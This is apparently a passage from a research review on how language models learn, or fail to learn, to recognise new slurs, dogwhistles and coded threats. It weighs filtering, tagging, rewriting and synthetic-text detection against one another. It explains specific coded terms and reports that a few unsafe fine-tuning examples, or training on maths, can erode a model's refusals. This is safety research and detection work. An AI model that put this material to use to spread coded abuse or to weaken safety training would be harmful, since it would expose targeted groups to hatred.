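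Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals differ by adding a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, shifting the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift tended to make the model refuse when the question wasn't added.

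These were requests to a chatbot, so the result may not fully apply to judgements about hateful posts. A probe can also be misleading. With enough labelled examples, it may learn to recognise abuse from general information about the words, and it may find information that the model never uses in its answers.

In a forced-choice test, the researcher shows the model the news report and the comment about Syrians and asks which one is hate speech, so a model that would flag both has to choose. If it refuses, the researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "first" and "second" as the next word. Each pair should appear in both orders, in case the model favours one position. The wording of the prompt also matters. In tests by Zhang, He and colleagues, Llama 2's precision and recall differed by 12 to 33 points when it had to fill in a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", but were fairly balanced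 when it also had to explain its answer.

Fine-tuning can change whether a model refuses without changing much of its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the models' internal judgement of harm. A few hundred labelled posts might similarly teach a model to answer, or to stop flagging quoted insults, without teaching it much new about abuse. No published study seems to have tested this for hate speech.

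Such a test would need to keep some slurs and coded phrases out of the fine-tuning examples. If the model then correctly labels posts containing them, it probably knew them from pretraining, provided that the rest of each post doesn't make the label obvious. If it improves only on the slurs in the examples, fine-tuning probably supplied the missing knowledge. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models still performed worse than unfiltered ones after fine-tuning, which suggests that they lacked more than a willingness to answer.

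## New slurs and coded threats that old data cannot teach

Developers can preserve a model's knowledge of older abuse by keeping human-written text from before chatbots existed, but that archive will not contain insults invented later. A model can learn those only from newer text, where machine-written pages are most common, or from information supplied while it is in use. Even commercial models can define few words that appeared after their training data ends. Giving them a handful of example posts helps a lot, but someone has to notice the new term first.

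### Why abusive vocabulary keeps changing

People constantly coin new insults and labels. Users of Incels, a misogynist forum, name types of men who cannot find a partner by adding "-cel" to other words, as in "tallcel". *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 1,500 such words. Social media users also respell or replace words to avoid automatic moderation. Examples in *Stronger Together* (2025) include "unalive" for "kill" and "yt" for "white people".

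Other insults are ordinary words with a new meaning. "Gammon", a kind of ham, has become a political insult. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) presents a lexicon of 19 English words that gained a derogatory meaning but kept their harmless ones. Together these words have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones. A model trained on old text has learned such words, but may interpret a new insult in its old sense.

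A dogwhistle is a phrase whose hateful meaning only insiders know. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most listeners but "Jewish" to some antisemites. Such a phrase stops working once outsiders recognise it, so exposing it gives its users a reason to find another. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder. His name worked as a coded appeal to white voters until critics called the advertisement racist.

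### What outdated text costs

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of outdated text separately from the effect of toxicity filters. They pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks with examples sorted by year, and tested it on every year. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, and fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test data did not remove this loss. Each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores more, by 2.8 points on average, though the loss ranged from 0.2 to 5.6 points depending on the task.

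If these losses add up steadily, pretraining data that is five years out of date lowers performance by about 2 points, and equally old fine-tuning data lowers it by about 14. Recent labelled examples would then matter more than recent web pages. But the tasks involved news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, and none was about hate speech. A model can also fail on new slurs with little effect on its average score, because few test posts depend on them. Performance also fell faster when the test text was newer than the pretraining data, as it always is with a new slur, than when it was older.

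The evidence on hate speech itself is less clear than it looks. Franzese and colleagues cite Florio and colleagues (2020), whose detectors lost more than 10% to 15% of their macro-F1 on posts from a distant period. In *Hatevolution*, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022.

Much of GPT-4o's decline probably comes from a fall in the share of hateful posts, which lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if a model's judgement is no worse. One small model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the test posts fell from about 50% to 29%. If so, GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 36%. GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts.

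A second experiment in *Hatevolution* is more informative about new words. The researchers used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences in which the second sentence replaced one word with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models judged one sentence hateful and the other not in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. An unfamiliar word can evidently change a model's judgement even when the word is harmless.

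### Tests on coded abuse

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles and prompted GPT-3 to define them. Only 8.5% of its answers contained the hidden meaning when the prompt gave no help, compared with 54.3% when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle is and hinted that the term had a secret meaning. Across all prompts, GPT-3 was right more often about terms from mainstream politics (56.0%) than about terms from the internet (29.4%). Internet terms tend to be newer, but newspapers and books also mention them less, so age alone may not explain the gap.

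The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised dogwhistles from articles that expose them rather than learned them from posts that use them. If so, chatbot-written explanations of known dogwhistles could help later models recognise those terms, but not terms that nobody has exposed. Dogwhistles also made detection less reliable. Perspective API gave hateful sentences much lower toxicity scores when a dogwhistle replaced the name of the group.

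Later models still take coded terms literally. Some French internet users sarcastically write "Suédois" (Swedes) for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. In an example from *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o mini took the word to mean Swedes. Models can also miss threats of violence through such mistakes. On Incels, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger, but Llama 3.3 explained it as extreme distress or rage.

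That example comes from de Kock and colleagues, who asked Llama 3.3 70B to define 300 terms from Incels and 300 from Stormfront, the white supremacist forum. Experts on these groups judged 44.7% of the Incels definitions correct when the prompt contained only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is. They judged 90.3% correct when the prompt had fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. For Stormfront, 73.5% of the definitions were correct with ten posts, hardly more than with one. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which readers often cannot work out from context. "KLASP", for example, stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

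Models also differ in the mistakes they make. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, which is similar to coded abuse but milder. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score.

### Words from before and after the cutoff

None of these tests separates terms that are older than a model's training data from newer ones. The best evidence that does so concerns new Korean words, most of them harmless. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 of these words and asked 21 models to define them, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that used it. The table shows the percentage of correct definitions for words that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff.

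| Models | Before cutoff, word alone | After cutoff, word alone | Before cutoff, with a sentence | After cutoff, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial models (average) | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| 8 open models (average) | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

Models may have guessed the meanings of some newer words from their parts, as a reader who knows "incel" can guess "tallcel". Seeing a word in one sentence helped about as much as having the word in use during the training period, but commercial models still failed to define two-thirds of the newer words. They did much better at choosing which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, getting 83.3% right for newer words. A moderation model may need only a rough sense of a word, so the definition scores could overstate the problem.

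However, the results could understate the problem for coded abuse, because Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings, which include many dogwhistles. The people who coined the Korean words were also not generally trying to hide what they meant.

Even a model with a recent training cutoff may not know new words. Five models that Kim and colleagues examined more closely could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2020 and 2024. Most average scores were between 30 and 50 out of 100, although most of the models were released after most of the words appeared. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the words are rare.

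### How many examples a model needs

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) counted how many of a training set's 97 million documents contained the answer to each of several thousand general-knowledge questions. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when at least 51 documents contained the answer as when one to five did. Models with 561 million parameters answered hardly any of the questions, however common the answers were. The number of mentions does not fully determine what a model learns, though. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot others that appeared more than 1,000 times.

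How much a model learns from a set of texts also depends on how much other text is mixed in. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a 70-million-parameter model trained on web pages mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model recalled almost nothing from them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. When they made up more than 30%, it began to recall them. The researchers attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever most improves its predictions overall. Larger models can start recalling the biographies when they make up a smaller share of the text.

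Suppose a new slur appears in 300 posts on a forum that blocks crawlers, and a third of the posts reach a developer by other routes. Filters then remove half of those, leaving 50. If chatbot-written paraphrases replace a quarter of the remainder, about 38 posts are left to train the model. In this made-up case, crawler blocking and filters remove 250 examples, and sanitising removes only about 12. An old slur can lose the same proportion and still have thousands of examples left in the archives.

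In a training run of 17 trillion tokens, the length of Trinity Large's, 38 posts would mean one mention every 450 billion tokens. Each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens in the run where the small model learned almost nothing. Current models are vastly larger, though, and the posts around a slur give clues to its meaning, unlike the random birth dates in the biographies. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many examples a large model needs to learn a slur, so these figures show only how rare a new term can be.

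Training a model further on new posts can help. De Kock and colleagues trained XLM-T, an older multilingual model, on about 9 million posts each from the Stormfront and Incels forums before fine-tuning it to detect hate speech. The Stormfront posts improved its detection of hatred of immigrants, and the Incels posts its detection of misogyny. But a few examples may not be enough, since *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) cites evidence that rare facts remain hard to learn even with substantial fine-tuning.

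### Glossaries, policies and search results

A developer could avoid retraining by giving the model the missing information in its prompt. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, gave eight open models a widely used definition of antisemitism, with and without its official examples. Adding the examples did not reliably improve the models' judgement of tweets. A prompt that led the models through five steps, such as checking for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, helped all eight.

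With that prompt, and a majority vote over 30 answers, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic tweets. On a smaller, earlier version of the dataset, it scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 reported for a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on labelled posts. So a good prompt can sometimes replace fine-tuning, at least for a well-known form of hatred. But the models still wrongly flagged news reports, quotations and even a misspelling of "likes" that formed a slur. Defining hate in a policy also doesn't teach a model what an unfamiliar word means.

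A glossary can help a model recognise new slurs and coded threats if the model also judges which meaning a post intends. Simple keyword matching is bad at telling meanings apart. Franzese and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of up to 76% when researchers used it to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. Glossaries also lag behind usage. Franzese and colleagues started their own lexicon with more than 21,000 entries from existing lists. They kept only words for which the online dictionary Wiktionary recorded both a harmless and an offensive meaning, which excluded any word whose offensive meaning nobody had yet written down.

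Search results have a similar limit. In the experiments by Gu, Jedidi and Lin, giving a 2.2-billion-parameter model a passage that contained the answer raised its accuracy on one set of questions from about 25% to 50%. Models still did better when the answer had also appeared in their training data, and irrelevant documents made them worse. A search for a dogwhistle is likely to return many irrelevant documents, because most people use the phrase innocently. De Kock and colleagues met this problem with "apache", which refers to a transphobic meme, when all ten posts they supplied were about helicopters.

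If nobody has documented a term, a model can still try to infer its meaning from posts, as Llama 3.3 did. But de Kock and colleagues had already picked out the terms and told the model they were in-group language. A moderation system usually checks one post at a time, with nothing to mark "Swedes" as suspicious.

Finding such terms automatically is much harder than defining them. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave several systems a fifth of the known dogwhistles in each collection of posts and tested whether they could find the rest. On a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, existing methods scored no more than about 6 out of 100. The researchers' own system, which looked for posts similar to those with known dogwhistles and could use a language model to pick out the coded phrases, scored 2 to 20 points higher, depending on the collection.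 All the target terms were already on researchers' lists, so some may have appeared in the language models' training data, an advantage the models would not have with a new term.

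## Keeping harmful language in training without making models harmful

Developers can keep harmful text in a training set and still limit what a model learns to do with it. They can mark the text, add an explanation to it, or use it only to train a separate moderation model. They can also limit how much model-written text replaces it. Most experiments on these methods measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, so there is little direct evidence that the methods help a model recognise abuse.

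| Remedy | Original wording | Main cost | Evidence on recognising abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show harmful words only as context | Kept | Labelling individual words | Better recognition in one small model |
| Tag harmful text | Kept | Labelling the whole corpus | Indirect |
| Add a content warning | Kept | Generating the warnings | None found |
| Rewrite with an explanation | Mostly lost | Generating billions of tokens | None found |
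| Give model-written text less weight | Kept, unless a program mistakes it for machine text | False alarms | None found |
| Train a separate moderation model | Kept in a special corpus | Labelling, security, strain on annotators | Gains for particular forums |

### Marking harmful text

In the OLMo experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model saw toxic words as context but did not learn to predict them, and its recognition of toxic language improved. Rathi and Radford used the same technique, called loss masking, on medical text. They compared it with replacing the medical tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. Relearning the medical knowledge later took about four times as much text after replacement as after masking. The masked model had evidently learned something from words it saw only as context. This makes masking better suited to developers who want a model to keep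 knowledge than to those who want to remove it.

Tagging goes further by training the model on the full harmful text with a label attached. Google added toxicity markers to part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 model, as Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *Toxicity of the Commons*.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested tagging unsafe text in the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They then inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in the unsafe documents, about one for every 20 tokens. Safe documents got no tags, so the tag reliably signalled harmful content.

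The tag can also steer the finished model. As the model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each, and drops the half with the highest probabilities. If the probabilities for four continuations are 1%, 3%, 20% and 60%, SafeBeam discards the last two and favours whichever of the others is more likely as ordinary text.

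Tags worked much better when they were present from pretraining onwards. After later training on maths problems, a model pretrained with tags complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model whose tags were first introduced in fine-tuning.

The nearest evidence on recognition comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted probes to the final layer of similar models and tested how well the probes separated safe from unsafe web documents. The probes did best on models that had trained with tags from the start. Without tags, starting the other safety measures early made only a slight difference.

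This result is limited evidence about the models' grasp of hate speech. The probe's labels came from the same scoring scheme that determined where the tags went, so the test partly measured what the models had learned from the tags. "Unsafe" also covers fraud, hacking and sexual content, so the probe could succeed even if the models distinguished hate speech poorly.

### Rewriting with an explanation

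Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful documents. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite those scored 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, with explanations of why the subject was sensitive. This produced more than 100 billion tokens, a large amount compared with the 600 billion used to train such a model. They turned documents scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics.

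After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after further training on maths problems, which can weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this further training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
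| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Full method, including tags | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model more compliant with harmful requests than training on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. Rewriting lowered compliance to about five points below the unfiltered level, and adding refusals and ethics articles lowered it by almost 14 more. These additions teach the model how to behave, so much of the improvement may have little to do with understanding harm.

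Sam and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used this material to test when safety measures should begin. They introduced the rewrites, refusals and other measures either from the start of pretraining or after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60%. One model trained on safe text throughout. In ordinary use, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that never switched was the least safe. With SafeBeam, which relies on the tags, introducing the measures from the start worked best.

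Models that switched later were also trained on less of the new material, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the models trained on the most new material were not always the safest. Deleting unsafe documents may also have reduced general knowledge. The model trained with the rewrites from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, while the one trained on safe text throughout answered 6.0%.

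### Whether the wording survives

Rewriting of this kind removes much of the language that a hate speech detector needs. Maini and colleagues wanted every sentence to be safe when read on its own, and they found that phrases on a list of harmful expressions became much rarer in the rewritten text. One example is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and connects it to racism. The opening of this conversation leaves out the town, the date and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

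A rewrite loses less when its explanation names the insult. For example, a rewrite of the comment about the refugee hostel could explain why comparing refugees to vermin is dangerous.

Arnett and colleagues keep the original wording in more cases. They work with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A small classifier called Celadon scores each text from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Texts with a low total stay as they are. If the total is between 4 and 6, or if a text scores 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, Llama 3.1 adds a content warning that explains why the text may be harmful. It rewrites only texts with a total of 7 or more.

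Under these rules, the hostel comment would probably score 3 for hatred based on origin and 3 for its call for arson. With a total of 6, it would keep its wording and have an explanation added. Llama would rewrite it only if it also showed another kind of hatred, such as contempt for the refugees' religion.

Rewriting the most harmful texts can reverse what the author meant. When a text contained only hate, Llama turned it into an argument against hate. A later model would then be trained on a plea for tolerance instead of the original abuse.

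Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the results, so the benefit of the warnings is unknown. The benefit may depend on whether the warning comes after the abuse, because a model then has to use the abusive text to predict the warning.

### Why filtering suits dangerous biology better

*Deep Ignorance* makes a strong case for deleting some dangerous text. The researchers removed documents about biology that could bear on weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and some versions then used a classifier to keep the harmless ones. The strictest version deleted about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens of text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing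 power used for training.

Filtering toxic text has not given comparable protection. *Deep Ignorance* tested models from Maini and colleagues and found that those trained on filtered text were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than those trained on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text also remained vulnerable to prompts designed to override their safety training.

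The team offers a speculative explanation that distinguishes knowledge from propensities. A laboratory method is precise, and few documents describe it, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning it. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can develop such tendencies even if the most obvious examples are missing.

The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it. The biology and toxicity results come from separate experiments with different model sizes, filters and tests. A better test would remove both kinds of text from the same corpus and compare the effects.

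Rathi and Radford's work on medicine adds some support, since their models could learn to respond sensibly to a subject despite little earlier training on it. After being trained to refuse medical questions, a model whose earlier training data contained no medical tokens refused such questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, but refused other questions hardly any more often. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

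If the distinction is right, understanding coded abuse is more like knowing biology than like being rude, because it depends on precise facts. Few documents explain that "going ER" is the Incels phrase for a mass murder of women. A toxicity filter could delete those documents, leaving a model that can still be insulting but doesn't recognise the threat.

### Limiting model-written text

Developers could instead try to stop sanitised text from crowding out human writing. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used an AI-text detector to decide how often each document should appear in training. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote a document, the document's weight is proportional to

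(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1. With b at 1, a document with a q of 0.2 is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with a q of 0.9. With b at 2, it is 64 times as likely. The method never has to decide for certain who wrote a text, and it can draw the same document up to ten times.

The detector was 94.8% accurate on the kinds of text it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 86.1% on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, a model whose output was not in its training data. It was also biased towards labelling text as machine-written, probably because only 29% of its training examples were human. The best cut-off was about 0.87 instead of the usual 0.5.

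Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over repeated rounds on mixtures of Wikipedia articles and model output. Their weighting method lowered perplexity in all 12 comparisons with training on the whole mixture, by 26% in one and by 1% to 7% in the others. When human and synthetic text were equally common, it also did better than training on the human text alone. The experiment did not cover pretraining, and Wikipedia articles contain little abuse, so it does not show whether the method would preserve rare slurs.

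Records of where text came from would be more reliable than guesses. A developer that has a model rewrite web pages already knows which versions are synthetic, and can keep each original beside its rewrite. Text from elsewhere seldom comes with such records. Chatbot providers could help by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a program can look for, but this wouldn't help identify text from models that don't add one.

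Text archived before chatbots existed is certain to be human-written, but its language can be dated. In one of Common Corpus's newspaper collections, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of the word "bitch", but all of them referred to female dogs or other animals, so a model could not learn the modern insult from them.

### Human writing that looks synthetic

AI-text detectors can mistake repetitive human writing for machine text, which is a risk for abuse because people often repeat the same insults. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measured such errors for a program that screens whole collections before training. It looks at the variety of words, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then measures the distance from a sample of human text:

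s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements for the new text, μ contains their averages in the human sample, and Σ describes how much they vary and move together. With a single measurement, s is the number of standard deviations from the average. If word variety averages 0.60 in human text with a standard deviation of 0.05, a collection at 0.45 has an s of 3.

The researchers aimed for a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of human documents. They first set it using the same 15 documents from which they had calculated the averages, then recalibrated it using 100 others.

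| Type of text | Wrongly flagged at first | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| News | 0% | 5.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Legal contracts | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Clinical notes | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Recalibration solved most of the problem, but only because each type of text had its own sample for comparison. The test was also very small, with 30 documents of each type in each of three runs. All the types except source code came from templates instead of real documents.

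Neither Drayson and colleagues nor Myakala and colleagues set out to measure errors on dialect, second-language English or abusive posts. The detector in La Cava and colleagues' Reddit study flagged repetitive, unpunctuated comments from before ChatGPT's release as machine-written, which is one warning sign. But machine text is seldom rude, so a detector might learn to treat an insult as a sign of a human author. Drayson and colleagues' method would then make abusive posts more common in training.

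A detector's false alarms could do as much damage as the sanitised text. In the earlier example, a training set lost about 9,300 of its 43,000 harmful documents to dilution. A detector that wrongly discarded 21.1% of the 43,000 would remove about 9,100, and one that wrongly discarded 4.4% would remove about 1,900.

The benefit of deleting suspect text is also uncertain. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic, then deleted the batches with the highest scores. A model fine-tuned on the remainder recalled the facts equally well whether they had deleted nothing or 60% of the batches, so the synthetic text had done no harm that deletion could undo. When they deleted 75%, they removed some of the facts too, and recall fell.

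### When a few unsafe examples do damage

Developers have good reason to be wary of harmful data. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless conversations, both alone and with fewer than 100 unsafe ones added. GPT-4o then sorted the models' answers to harmful requests into five categories. The table gives the percentage in the worst category, first without the unsafe examples and then with them. Each column uses a different source of unsafe examples.

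| Model | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.7 → 9.3 | 62.0 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.3 → 17.3 | 52.0 → 68.0 | 47.3 → 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 → 40.7 | 62.0 → 86.0 | 56.0 → 60.0 |

The rate rose in all nine comparisons, although unsafe examples made up less than 1% of the data. The size of each rise is uncertain because the tests appear to have been small. The percentages are consistent with only 10 prompts for XSTest-response and 30 for the others, with five answers to each prompt. If so, the largest increase was from 31 to 43 out of 50 answers.

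These examples also differ from abusive posts in a pretraining corpus because they include harmful requests followed by willing answers, such as advice on persuading people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. Training on them teaches a model to comply with such requests. A hostile forum thread doesn't teach that, though it can still make a model's language more toxic, as 4chan text did in the experiment by Li and colleagues before further treatment.

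So developers have more reason to remove unsafe answers from fine-tuning data than to remove every insult from pretraining data. But it is hard to find those answers without also deleting refusals. Jiao and colleagues tested methods that trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, and simpler methods that look for similar examples. When the harmless data included refusals of harmful requests, many of these methods flagged the refusals too. One similarity method's detection score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.989 to 0.585, where 1 is perfect. The guard model WildGuard's score fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Cleaning the data therefore relies on a classifier that can recognise harm, which is another reason to preserve that ability in at least some models.

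### Separate models for moderation

A developer can train one model for general use and another on text rich in abuse. The earlier experiment by de Kock and colleagues suggests that this can work, since extra training on posts from Stormfront and Incels helped a model detect the kinds of hatred common on those forums. The second model doesn't have to generate text. Celadon, for example, outputs only scores, so it can't write abusive replies as a chatbot might.

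Celadon also shows why specialised data can matter. A classifier built for modern web text did poorly on Common Corpus, where it reacted to capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Arnett and colleagues therefore trained Celadon on about 640,000 passages from the collection. It labels 100,000 texts in five minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for Llama 3.1. Adjusted for the rarity of high scores, its accuracy was between 70% and 75% in the five categories. But this accuracy measures agreement with Llama's labels, so Celadon could repeat Llama's mistakes and still score well.

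Collections of abusive text can be misused, and researchers disagree about sharing them. Arnett and colleagues published their labelled data because they believe the benefits of openness outweigh the risk that some people may use it to spread prejudice. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models but withheld the documents it had filtered out. One of its sources, a collection of biology papers, is available only to researchers who apply for access. A similar arrangement for abusive posts would let other teams check a detector without putting the whole collection on the open web, where crawlers could copy it.

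Restrictions on the model itself depend on how its owner releases it. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or control how people modify them. A platform that trains a text-writing model on abusive language can avoid losing control of it by keeping the model on its own servers and using only the labels it produces.

People still have to read some of the abuse. Arnett and colleagues reduced this burden by having people label just 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose a model and refine its instructions. Llama 3.1 then labelled two million passages. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have made the labels less accurate, and that they could not afford to have people check them all. The scores also depended on the model. Claude 3 Haiku often scored passages higher than the human annotators did and refused more often than the other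 models, while GPT-3.5 tended to give lower scores.

Developers could have annotators review only the test set and posts on which several models disagree. That would spare them most of the obvious abuse, but many of the remaining posts would be among the hardest to judge, so annotators would need more time per post, as well as breaks and support.
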